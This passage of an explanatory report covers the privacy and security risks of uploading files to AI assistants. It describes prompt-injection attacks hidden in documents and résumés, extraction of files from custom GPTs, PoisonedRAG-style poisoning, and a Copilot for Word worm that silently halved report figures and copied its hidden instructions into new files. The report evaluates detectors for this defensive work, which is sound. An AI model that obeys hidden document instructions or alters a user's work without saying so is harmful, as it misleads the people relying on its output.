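| ChatGPT | November 2026 | Until the user deletes the chat | If the training setting is on | Separately saved files |
| Claude | July 2026 | Until the user deletes the chat | If the user allows it | Flagged chats, up to 2 years |
| Gemini | May 2026 | 18 months by default | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Chats that people reviewed, up to 3 years |
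| Copilot, new app | October 2026 | Until the user deletes the chat | Not for foundation models | Saved memories |

Every provider also makes exceptions for legal obligations or security. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data, without identifying details, for up to five years. Later withdrawing permission or deleting the chat doesn't remove the data from models Anthropic has already trained.

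Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This partly protects the user's identity, but it also means that deleting a chat later doesn't delete the reviewed copy. It does little to protect other people named in an uploaded file. If a user uploads a job applicant's CV, the reviewer may not know who uploaded it but can still see the applicant's name.

Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from training on future chats and shortens their retention to 72 hours, though reviewers may still read them for safety reasons. Clicking a rating button can cause a confidential file to be kept far longer than normal. When a user sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects the previous 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads, and can keep reviewed material for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years.

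Such rules can change quickly, as they did for personal Microsoft accounts. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it would delete uploaded files within 30 days and never train Copilot's models on them. By December, it had extended the period to 18 months but still did not train on the files. By May 2026, it was training on uploaded files unless the user opted out or belonged to an excluded group, such as people under 18. It removed metadata and blurred faces before training.

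Microsoft reversed its policy on training with the new app and began moving users' files to OneDrive, its cloud storage. But according to Microsoft, the older app was still under the May rules in early December, so two Copilot users may have agreed to opposite terms on training.

### Work accounts

With a work account, the employer usually decides how long files are kept. Providers also make stronger promises about training than they do for personal accounts. OpenAI doesn't use content from ChatGPT Enterprise or its API to improve its models. In October 2026, Google ruled out training on business customers' content, or having people review it, without their permission. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* states that prompts and responses in its business chat aren't used to train foundation models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers only retention.

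| Product | Date of terms | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | July 2026 | Indefinite, even after a member leaves |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | July 2026 | Set by the employer |
| Claude for Work | June 2026 | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | June 2026 | 30 days, or longer for files the developer chooses to store |
| Gemini app for business | October 2026 | 3, 18 or 36 months, set by the employer |
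| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2025 | Files stay in OneDrive under the employer's policy |

The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, and the last one from Microsoft.

Some Anthropic customers have agreements under which the company retains none of their data. But since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. A customer who needs zero retention therefore has to check which model they are using as well as what their contract says.

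An employer may also be able to read what its staff upload. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise can export Library files through a compliance tool. Microsoft's tools let a company search uploaded files and keep copies of deleted conversations for a legal investigation. If an employee uploads a letter from her doctor to her work account, her employer might find it even if the provider never trains on it.

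Part of a file can leave the protected service through a web search. Microsoft says Copilot Chat may send words from an uploaded document to the Bing search engine if it needs them to understand the request. In its example, a user uploads an internal document on clean energy and asks whether another company has announced a similar approach. The search includes "clean energy policy", but not the document or the user's identity. Even a few words could be sensitive if the document described an unannounced takeover.

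A court order can override all these retention periods. In June 2025, *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reported that a court had ordered the company to keep consumer chats and standard API content indefinitely, even after users deleted them. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 again give 30 days, with an exception for legal obligations. Users can't plan for such an order because it may come after they upload a file.

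### What a file discloses that a message doesn't

An employee who uploads her department's order spreadsheet to ask about one late delivery discloses every supplier, price and contact in it, whereas typing the question would disclose only that delivery. Most of the people listed in the spreadsheet have no part in her question and will never know about the upload.

Office files can also contain material that she has forgotten or never saw:

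- Tracked changes in a Word file can preserve deleted sentences, with the name of the person who deleted them and the time.
- Comments may contain remarks that colleagues wrote only for each other.
- A chart on a slide can carry the whole workbook behind it.
- Document properties often name the author and the company.

Li found hidden sheets and cell comments even in public files. They may be more common in private ones, because organisations often clean documents before publishing them.

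If an extractor skips the comments in a file, they don't reach the model, but the provider has already received them in the original upload. Similarly, Microsoft removed metadata from consumer files before training on them, but this did not affect what the company stored.

The employee can avoid much of this by copying only the relevant rows into a new file. Word and Excel also have a tool that finds and removes comments and hidden data. Drawing a box over a name is not enough, as the supplier's old delivery terms showed.

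### Medical results

Suppose the employee receives a PDF of her blood tests and wants to know what one high value means. The PDF probably gives her full name, date of birth, patient number and doctor, as well as results she isn't asking about. She would disclose much less by typing only that value, its unit and the laboratory's normal range. But the assistant couldn't relate that value to her other results, so she may want to include those too, without her name.

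HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover a patient who uploads her own results to a consumer app, so the app's ordinary terms matter more than many users expect. Microsoft advises users of its older Copilot app not to share sensitive data, including health data, that they wouldn't want the company to use for the purposes in its privacy terms.

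The same app has an optional feature for this purpose, Copilot Health, which personalises its answers using health information from conversations, connected medical records and wearable devices. Users can view or delete their health profile, which gives them more control than an ordinary chat, but the feature also encourages them to collect much more health data in one place.

Clinics need a product that their contract covers. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to organisations. In any ChatGPT workspace with a HIPAA policy, the assistant can't draw on Library files automatically. The user has to attach each one, which reduces the risk that one patient's file enters an answer about another patient. Google says Gemini can support work under HIPAA, but as of October 2026 its agreement excluded Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Chrome. A doctor with a covered Gemini account could still break the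 rules by using either of those products with patient data.

### Financial reports

Besides the balance, a bank statement can show an employer, a landlord, medical payments and the names of friends who received money. If the employee wants help with her household budget, a table of dates, amounts and categories would usually be enough. She could make one from the statement in a few minutes, leaving out the account number and the names.

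Uploading a company's unpublished results risks disclosing them early. For example, a finance manager might upload a draft report to have its introduction shortened. The draft may contain a profit figure due to be published next week, which outsiders could use to trade shares. Switching off training on a personal account would not remove the risk, because the provider still stores the report and a reviewer may read it. A work account with web search turned off is safer, and uploading only the introduction is safer still.

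### How much sensitive material do employees upload?

*Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, June 2026) reports that employees' attempts to upload sensitive data to AI services rose by 93% in a year. IDM's *OpenAI Moves Beyond Chat with ChatGPT File Library* cites 2025 research finding that sensitive data made up 34.8% of what employees entered into ChatGPT, up from 11% in 2023.

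Security companies often produce figures like these using the software they sell to monitor or block uploads. They benefit when the problem looks large, and they decide what counts as sensitive. Their customers also aren't a random sample of employers.

The two figures also measure different things. The number of attempted uploads, which includes those the software blocked, would rise even if employees were just as careful as before, because more of them now use AI. The share of inputs that are sensitive doesn't grow merely because people use ChatGPT more, so its increase from 11% to 34.8% is better evidence that habits have changed. But that share also covers typed and pasted text, and a broader definition of "sensitive" could explain part of the increase.

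### Two incidents

In autumn 2025, the Dutch city of Eindhoven checked a sample of its outgoing traffic and found that staff had uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* summarises the Dutch press reports. The data included CVs and documents under the country's Youth Act, and most of it came from departments that provide care and support. On 23 October the city told the data protection authority and banned public AI websites for staff.

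At first, the city could not establish how much staff had uploaded. The broadcaster NOS reported in June 2026 that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The city had asked OpenAI to delete the documents, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it had done so, and the city could not check because the files were on OpenAI's servers.

The second incident involved poor storage. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious person downloaded the files.

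Many people use a model through another company's app, which can keep its own copy of every upload. The model provider's deletion and training terms don't apply to that copy. Someone using an app built on an OpenAI model therefore needs to read the app's terms as well as OpenAI's.

In *Public AI App Data Exposure*, Jungco (2026) advises companies to verify what was exposed, preserve evidence, contain the risk, and check whether they must notify anyone. An employee's first instinct may be to delete the chat, but that could destroy the best record of what she uploaded while leaving the saved file in place.

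### Files inside custom assistants

People who build custom assistants can also upload files to them, and other users may be able to extract those files. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined this risk in custom GPTs, which anyone can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Of the 651,022 GPTs in its July 2024 data, 24% contained files uploaded by their builders.

The researchers then tried to download the original files from 450 randomly chosen GPTs.

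| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that gave up files |
|---|---:|---:|
| On | 296 | 284 (96%) |
| Off | 154 | 0 |

OpenAI had blocked users from downloading the GPT builder's files, but the block covered only the original files. Code Interpreter put those files in a sandbox, and users could download new copies that the GPT made there.

Files could still leak with the tool switched off. When a GPT searched its files, OpenAI's server sent the full text of some of them to the user's browser, although the chat page did not display it. This affected 55% of the files in the GPTs the researchers examined. Some builders had told their GPTs to keep the files secret. In six cases this stopped the download, but the text was still available through the search tool.

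The files included internal documents from a listed company worth about $400 million and training materials that cost more than $2,000. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 PDFs and found that 163 carried copyright notices forbidding reproduction, so some builders may have uploaded material they had no right to share.

An earlier study, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), found that GPTs one user opened at about the same time shared a sandbox, so the last one opened could read the others' files. An attacker could build a GPT to do this and open it after the GPTs whose files they wanted.

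OpenAI acknowledged Shen and colleagues' report, but there seems to be no published retest, so it is unclear whether either method still works. A builder can avoid the risk by uploading only what every user of the assistant may see. If a purchasing department builds a GPT to answer suppliers' questions, the maximum prices the department will pay don't belong in the files.

### Duties to people named in a file

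Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data, even if it only wants a document summarised. If a provider handles the data on its behalf, the two also need a contract that limits what the provider may do. Microsoft agrees to act on the customer's behalf for prompts and responses in its business chat, but for searches sent to Bing it decides for itself, within the law, how to use the data.

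Personal accounts give an employer much less control. Google cites its legitimate interests as a legal basis for using uploads to improve its products, and says it may process data about other people to answer a user's request. If an employee uploads a customer's complaint to her personal Gemini account, the customer can't change the account's privacy settings and probably doesn't know about the upload. The GDPR generally exempts people who handle data for purely private purposes, but the employee is handling it for work.

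An unauthorised upload can count as a data breach. The organisation must then normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Lawyers, doctors and some other professionals also have a duty of secrecy, which extends to information that isn't personal data, such as a company's plan to sue a competitor. The duty limits who may see the information at all, so an upload can break it even if the user has opted out of training. Whether it does depends on the country, the profession's rules, the contract with the provider and sometimes the client's consent. Removing the client's name may not help if the remaining facts could describe only one company.

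## Can misleading or hostile files be caught before the model reads them?

Detectors can catch many misleading or hostile files before the model reads them, but no published detector catches every kind, and some also flag a lot of ordinary files. Each detector's strengths and weaknesses depend mainly on what it inspects.

| What the detector inspects | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
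| Extracted text | Suspicious commands | False facts, and whether a reader can see the text |
| File structure | Invisible text, misleading fonts, hidden sheets | Whether the feature is harmless |
| Rendered page | Suspicious text that a reader could see | Text that only an extractor outputs |
| Extracted text and rendered page | Differences between the two | Instructions that are visible on the page |

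### Checking the extracted text

Suppose the page of the supplier's quotation shows a total of 9,200, but the filter receives "Total: 4,200". The extractor has passed on the characters without their size, colour or position, so the filter can't tell that the employee saw a different number. The filter also has no command to detect, because the text contains only a plausible price.

A text filter can recognise a hidden command but can't tell it from a visible one. Honest documents, such as articles about computer security, sometimes quote such commands. Murray (2025) points out that the *PhantomLint* paper itself quotes many of them in plain view, so a text filter would probably raise false alarms on it.

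In job applications, hidden text adds false facts more often than it gives the model instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found that about 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening. In more than 90% of those, the text added things like skills or work experience and gave no instructions.

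The researchers also ran three general-purpose text detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text.

| Detector | Manipulated résumés caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard, a trained classifier | 5 | About 6 |
| A language model asked to judge the text | 7 | About 5 |
| DataSentinel, a specially trained language model | 87 | More than 9,000 |

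DataSentinel caught most of the manipulated résumés only because it flagged nearly everything. The other two detectors look for explicit commands, which few of these résumés contained.

*ResumeShield* (2026) attributes the weakness to applicants' text reaching the part of the input that carries instructions. Separating that text from the instructions should help against hidden commands. It would help less against an invented skill, which can mislead the model even if it treats the whole résumé as information.

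A text detector can also perform much better in a test than it would against real attacks. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. A simple model based on word frequencies classified every file in the held-out test set correctly. But their software had wrapped each planted instruction in a fixed marker, and the model relied heavily on markers and other artificial phrases. Real attackers would have no reason to include these, so the researchers don't count the perfect score as evidence that the model works. PromptGuard found only 25% of the injected files in the same test.

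### Checking the file's structure

A detector can recover some of the missing evidence by reading the file before an extractor reduces it to plain text. Liu and Ming built a PDF scanner that does this by looking for features such as replacement text, drawing commands that paint nothing, switched-off layers and incomplete font tables, regardless of what the text means. On academic papers it took less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on average, while rendering the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds.

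The researchers' scanner flagged test files for all 25 PDF mechanisms in their study, but this is weak evidence because they had written its rules for those mechanisms. They also ran it on two large collections of ordinary PDFs, which gives a better idea of how it would work in practice.

| Reason for the flag | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| False declaration of the text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
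| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Reliance on font fallback | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The font rule flags so many academic papers because LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, often produces PDFs whose fonts lack a ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these flags by hand, and all were harmless. A journal that rejected every flagged PDF would lose about one in 15 legitimate papers to the font rule alone. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block them.

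In a test on seven samples from another research toolkit, the detector flagged five. It missed instructions in a file's metadata and in invisible Unicode characters, which its rules don't cover.

Office files are similarly difficult to check because legitimate ones can also contain hidden sheets and stored formula results. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that checking only for the presence of such features has limits.

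CrackedPDFs tests whether a detector can learn the difference between harmless and hostile structure. Besides the clean and injected versions of a document, it includes harmless variants, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing that software has altered the file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian score detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of hostile files caught):

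F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, the better of two models that used only the files' structure scored 0.651. A hybrid model that also received the extracted text, without the artificial markers, scored 0.960. It caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the hybrid, its score fell to 0.500, which suggests that it had originally learned a real difference between injected and harmless files.

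The detector did worse on some hiding methods absent from its training. With acrostics, which spread a message across separate letters or words, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The benchmark contains no scanned documents, and nobody adapted the attacks to get past the detector. The 0.960 score therefore doesn't measure how the detector would handle a PDF from a supplier determined to evade it.

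Some extractors already filter out suspicious text. OpenDataLoader, an open-source PDF extractor, advertises protection against hidden prompts. In Liu and Ming's tests, it removed text that was tiny, flattened to zero height or on a switched-off layer, but it let through the other eight kinds of hidden text. It also output the wrong text for a file with a false font table and for two files that tested reading order.

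Kimi's file service usually removed hidden paragraphs but often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible word. Those characters could matter more than a hidden paragraph if they changed an order number or a supplier's bank account number.

### Comparing the text with the page

PhantomLint, Murray's program for PDFs and web pages, looks for commands that a text extractor outputs but a human reader can't see. It searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten suspicious phrases. For each match, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the passage, renders that area as an image and runs OCR on it. If the suspicious words are missing from the OCR result, the program reports them as hidden. This check doesn't require knowing how the author hid them.

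Murray tested the program on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test files with commands hidden in different ways | 26 | 26 |
| Real documents with hidden commands | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with visible commands | 6 | 0 |
| Papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference | 3,257 | 3 |

All three flags on conference papers were false alarms caused by OCR errors. The false-alarm rate of 0.092% is low enough for a conference to check each flag by hand. The program took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, which is acceptable for a conference but slow for someone waiting for a chat reply.

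The perfect detection rate is less convincing, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases much like those on PhantomLint's list. An attacker who words the command differently might get past the first step, and a false price would never match the list. The organisers of ICML had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. Either the authors had removed the prompts by then or PhantomLint missed them.

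A vision model can find hidden text by comparing the page image with the extracted text, without needing a list of phrases to search for. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 each résumé's page images and extracted text, and asked which extracted passages were missing from the images. They also built a cheaper detector, which measures the size of each piece of text, its contrast with the background and how much ink it leaves on the page. The detector sends only suspicious passages to GPT-5, which decides whether they look like manipulation or a formatting accident.

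| | Measurements, then GPT-5 | GPT-5 compares page and text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Cost per 1,000 résumés | $0.10 | $13.40 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 86% | 93% |

The detectors made different mistakes. The full comparison sometimes reported visible text as missing, while the other detector flagged decorative text and the remains of watermarks. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had flagged, and the flags were correct in every case. The full comparison also timed out on some long résumés, mostly ones over 20 pages, so it would need to process a contract page by page.

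It is less clear how many manipulated résumés both detectors missed. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither had flagged and found no hidden text. But a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 résumés, which is more than twice the roughly 720 real cases the two detectors together found in this part of the data.

These comparisons all check for extra text in the extracted view but not for text that the extractor dropped, so a manual that had lost its pressure limit would pass.

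### Rebuilding what Office displays

Li's defence, Prism, works out what a person would see in an Office file and gives the model that version. Because it starts from the display rules, it can restore dropped text as well as remove hidden text. It works through most of a Word or Excel file without rendering it:

1. It collects the text, cell values and positioned objects from the file's parts. It includes a header, footer or footnote only if the main document refers to it.
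2. It removes anything the default view hides, such as hidden rows. It also removes white text, but only where the page is white.
3. It applies the display rules, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays 1,000 becomes 1,000.
4. It puts the pieces in order and outputs them as text.

This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per file, compared with 63 for the converter markitdown. It is possible because the specification defines exactly how these features should appear.

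The specification does not define every detail of layout, so different programs may put the same floating text box in different places. If a Word page reads "the contract is valid" and a floating text box adds "not" between the last two words, moving the box could change the meaning.

In such cases, Prism renders the file with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and has a vision model read both results. If both readings give the same order, Prism uses it. Otherwise, it reports that the passage is ambiguous.

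The rendering check takes about 12 seconds per file. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word files and 99% of presentations need it. At those rates, the check would add about eight minutes of processing for a thousand spreadsheets and more than three hours for a thousand presentations.

Prism corrected all five of Li's original attacks. Li then made 28 more files, seven for each of the four attacks that don't depend on layout, with different values, wording and hiding places. The fast part of Prism recovered the displayed view in all 28. Three models gave wrong answers in all 84 trials with markitdown's text and in none with Prism's.

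In a separate test of 26 slide layouts, the rendering check found the right order in all 14 that had only one sensible reading, including eight that were attacks.

These are good results, but Li designed both the defence and the tests, and the 28 files use features that Prism already supports. The fast part doesn't yet cover charts or printed headers in Excel, or the places where PowerPoint can hide text.

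Very small text is another weakness. A passage half a point high got past both the fast part and a version of the rendering check that read the stored text of a converted PDF. The actual rendering check reads an image of the page, which may solve the problem, but Li has not tested it on text this small.

An operator can also keep its existing extractor and use Prism only to check the output. This would suit coding agents, which choose their own tools. To avoid flagging harmless slides, this mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it can miss a reversed contract clause if each text box is a separate line.

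In this mode, Prism flagged 5 of 193 ordinary files, or 2.6%. Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar documents could be from about 1% to 6%.

### Giving the model only page images

An operator can avoid the comparison by giving the model only page images, so that a false font table or an invisible paragraph cannot reach it. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against misleading PDFs, provided the product uses it for every file. Gemini's web chat, for example, lost most of this protection at 120 pages.

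Cost is one obstacle to rendering files as images. Li estimates that extracting an Office file's text is about a hundred times cheaper than rendering it for a vision model. Rendering also loses useful material that the page doesn't show, such as a spreadsheet's formulas.

Page images still contain any instructions visible on the page. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* measured how often six models followed such instructions, using 191 documents with planted commands. Each model received each document once as text and once as page images. One command told the model to add a marker to its answer, and another told it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

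The researchers also removed the commands and asked questions that required two separate passages. The last column compares the models' scores on images with their scores on text.

| Model | Added the marker: text → images | Replaced the answer: text → images | Score on images as a share of score on text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 99% → 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 30% → 1% | 89% |
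| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 103% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 31% → 0% | 101% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 0% → 0% | 101% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 4% → 0% | 97% |

Images helped most models considerably, but Qwen still replaced the answer in most trials and lost much of its accuracy. Most of the models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

The protection also weakened when the attacker could try several commands. With eight attempts per document, Qwen added the marker almost as often when it read images as when it read text. Gemini also lost most of the protection that images gave it against this command, but GPT-5-nano did not.

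The attacks on Qwen succeeded more often when the page was easier to read. A larger font and a higher resolution each raised the success rate of the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points. An operator could lower the resolution to give the employee some protection against such commands. But Qwen also answered ordinary questions less accurately at the coarsest setting, so the risk of a misread price would rise.

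Turning the images back into text with OCR can keep invisible text out, but it restores much of the model's tendency to follow visible commands. Qwen followed 42% of the commands when the researchers gave it OCR text from the pages, compared with 1% when it received the images and 71% when it received the original text.

A person may also overlook marks that software can read. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) lists low-contrast text inside an image as hidden from a human examiner but visible to a model. Murray found that an OCR program could read almost-white text on a white page, and had to blur low-contrast areas to bring what the program could read closer to what a person can see. Text read from a page image is therefore somewhere on the page, but the employee may never notice it.

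### How many alarms would be real?

Even a detector that catches every hostile file can produce mostly false alarms, because hostile files are rare. Suppose a company's staff upload 10,000 files a month, 10 of them hostile, and the detector catches all 10. If it also flags 2.6% of the other 9,990, as Prism did with ordinary Office files, it raises about 260 false alarms. Of the 270 alarms, 10 are real, or 3.7%. Checking all 270 at five minutes each would take more than 22 hours.

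The table repeats the calculation with the false-alarm rates of other detectors, again assuming that each catches all 10 hostile files.

| Detector and ordinary files tested | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PhantomLint, conference papers | 0.09% | 9 | 52% |
| Measurements and GPT-5, résumés | 0.18% | 18 | 36% |
| Prism, Office files | 2.6% | 260 | 3.7% |
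| CrackedPDFs hybrid, synthetic PDFs | 4.0% | 400 | 2.4% |
| PDF scanner's font rule, academic papers | 6.8% | 680 | 1.4% |

The researchers tested different kinds of files and the detectors look for different things, so these results don't rank the detectors. PhantomLint has few false alarms partly because it flags only text that resembles its ten phrases. It would probably miss some of the 10 hostile files, and all of them if they contained only false figures.

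How useful a detector's alarms are depends as much on the share of files that are hostile as on the detector itself. If 1% of 10,000 uploads were hostile, the same share as the hireEZ résumés with hidden text, a 2.6% false-positive rate would give 100 real alarms and about 257 false ones. A recruiter could reasonably have someone check each of them. A purchasing department that rarely receives a hostile file would soon learn to ignore the warnings, because nearly all of them would be false.

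An operator can save time by running a fast check on every file and a slow one only on the files it flags. Liu and Ming's scanner would take about 50 minutes to check 10,000 academic PDFs and would flag at most about 1,000 of them. The slow check, rendering the files and running OCR, would take roughly another five and a half hours for those, compared with about 55 hours for all 10,000. But any file the scanner misses never gets the slow check.

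False alarms also cause less trouble if the software corrects the text automatically, as Prism can, and nobody has to investigate. Some alarms counted as false are also useful, as several of Prism's five were. In the hypothetical company, a warning that the supplier had attacked the assistant would be wrong about 96% of the time, but a notice that quoted the hidden words would often be accurate, and the employee could ask the supplier about them.

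## Can the origin of a passage survive the conversion to text?

A passage's origin can survive the conversion, but only if the software stores it separately from the text and keeps it through every later step. Detectors check a file when it arrives, but a record of origin is also useful later, when the employee's assistant reuses the supplier's words in summaries, reports and future chats.

### Extraction, splitting and saving

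The parts of an Office file identify which text is a comment and who wrote it, but an extractor that outputs plain text merges those parts into one stream. Liu and colleagues point out that extractors also rarely record how they obtained a value. If an extractor takes a formula's stored result, the model receives a number with no note that Excel might display a different one.

The retrieval system then splits the text into chunks. Suppose page 40 of a supplier's contract file starts with the heading "Terms that applied until December 2025". A chunk from page 41 contains the old delivery terms but not the heading. If the index stores only the chunk's text, the model receives those terms with no indication that they have expired.

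More of the record disappears when someone saves the result. When the employee pastes the assistant's summary into a new Word file, Word lists her as the author. She puts the file in the department's shared folder, and her colleagues will treat it as her work, even though most of the facts and perhaps whole sentences came from the supplier.

### A Word document that copied its own instructions

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed how an attacker can exploit this last step in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents (En Klype Salt, *Context Collapse, Part 3*, 2026).

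The attack starts with a document that contains instructions in small white text. When a user gives Copilot this document as a source for a report, Copilot strips the formatting and passes all the text to the model. The instructions tell the model to alter the report and copy them into it. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, added the instructions in white text and mentioned neither change to the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

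The new report can then infect others. Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, not knowing that an attacker has compromised it. She uses the analysis to draft a financial report and shares the report with colleagues. When one of them uses it as a source, Copilot alters the next report too, even if the original analysis is gone. Security researchers call something that spreads this way a worm. Copilot can also find an infected file while searching a user's OneDrive for relevant material, without the user selecting it.

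| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released its first fix, a new editing feature called Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but a new version did |
| 10 April | Microsoft opened a second case |
| 8 June | Microsoft asked for a delay, which moved publication to 15 July |
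| 14 July | Microsoft released its second fix, an upgrade of the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy repeated the attack with the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published his account, with the attack still working |

Microsoft had 144 days, rather than the 90 that Måløy first set. He withheld the wording of the attack but described how it works, arguing that organisations can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about.

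Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". This is compatible with Måløy's results if Microsoft meant the particular prompts he had submitted, but fixing those prompts wouldn't cover the whole class of attack. Microsoft also said it blocks malicious instructions at several points and keeps strengthening these safeguards, but it gave no date for a complete fix.

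Microsoft and Måløy advise users to review what Copilot produces before they share it. This review helps if the employee compares each figure with her own records, but she won't see the copied instructions because they are white text on a white page.

Måløy doubts that a filter could solve the problem, because a model has to read a text to judge it, and so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* adds that a filter able to recognise such an attack would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a good objection to asking a model whether a text is hostile, but it applies less to detectors that compare the page's appearance with the extracted text, since they can find white text without understanding it.

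Måløy also suggests that generated documents include a record of their sources and of the model's edits. A company could use this record to find every report drafted from an infected file, though the record wouldn't stop an infection. Word itself would have to write the record, because a model following the attacker's instructions might leave out the infected source.

### How one upload reaches other people's answers

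The Word attack spreads through files that people or Copilot choose as sources for new documents. With a shared index, one upload can directly affect many people's answers. Suppose the purchasing department lets staff add files to a collection that everyone searches through the same assistant, and someone uploads a document with false payment terms for a supplier. When a colleague asks about those terms weeks later, the search returns the false chunk alongside the genuine ones. She has never seen the file, and the answer may not show who added it.

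Zou, Geng and colleagues showed how to do this deliberately in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The search must select the planted text for a question the attacker has chosen, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers wrote one part of each text to resemble the question and another to support the false answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced this to one text per question.

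A large collection therefore gives little protection, because the search looks for the closest match and ignores nearly everything else. The attacker must guess the question, but it is easy to predict that someone in a purchasing department will ask about payment terms. The planted text doesn't need to contain instructions, so a model that resists injections can still repeat it.

If the index stores the uploader's name and the date with every chunk, an administrator can remove everything that came from one account. The assistant could also show those details next to the answer. Neither measure prevents the first wrong answer, but without them the department may not be able to find its cause.

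### References to pages and cells

An assistant can give the location of each fact, such as a PDF page or spreadsheet cell. A reference the model writes itself can be as wrong as any other part of its answer. It is safer for the software to label each piece of text with its location before the model reads it, then check the model's reference against those labels.

A reference helps the employee catch a wrong figure only if it links to the original page. If a total of 9,200 on the page was extracted as 4,200, and the assistant's reference links to the extracted passage, the employee sees 4,200 again and the wrong figure seems confirmed.

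References also usually trace a passage back only one file. An assistant that draws on the infected quarterly report would cite a page of that report, not the market analysis that infected it.

### Signatures and content credentials

A supplier can sign a quotation digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the quotation and that nobody has changed the signed data since. A certificate links the key to a name, such as the supplier's company name.

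Content credentials extend this idea to a file's history. They are signed records that can list the software that made the file, the material that went into it and later edits. This is close to what Måløy proposes. The industry group C2PA maintains the main standard.

Both methods can show who vouches for a file, but not whether its contents are true. The supplier can sign a quotation that promises an impossible delivery date. A signature also doesn't show that the displayed and extracted views agree. If the supplier signs a PDF that has a misleading font table, the signature covers that table too. For Office files, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found gaps in the signatures themselves.

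In the Word case, a signature could make matters worse. If the employee signs the infected report before she shares it, her genuine signature gives her colleagues more reason to trust the file.

An extractor that outputs plain text also discards the signature. Software that uses the signature has to check it before extraction and attach the result to the text in some other way.

### Labels that decide what the assistant may do

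A trust label, which software attaches to a passage and keeps outside the model's control, can preserve the passage's origin after conversion to text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built around such labels at Microsoft. Each label records whether the text is trusted and who may read it.

When the software combines two texts, the result gets the stricter label. Trusted text combined with untrusted text becomes untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result:

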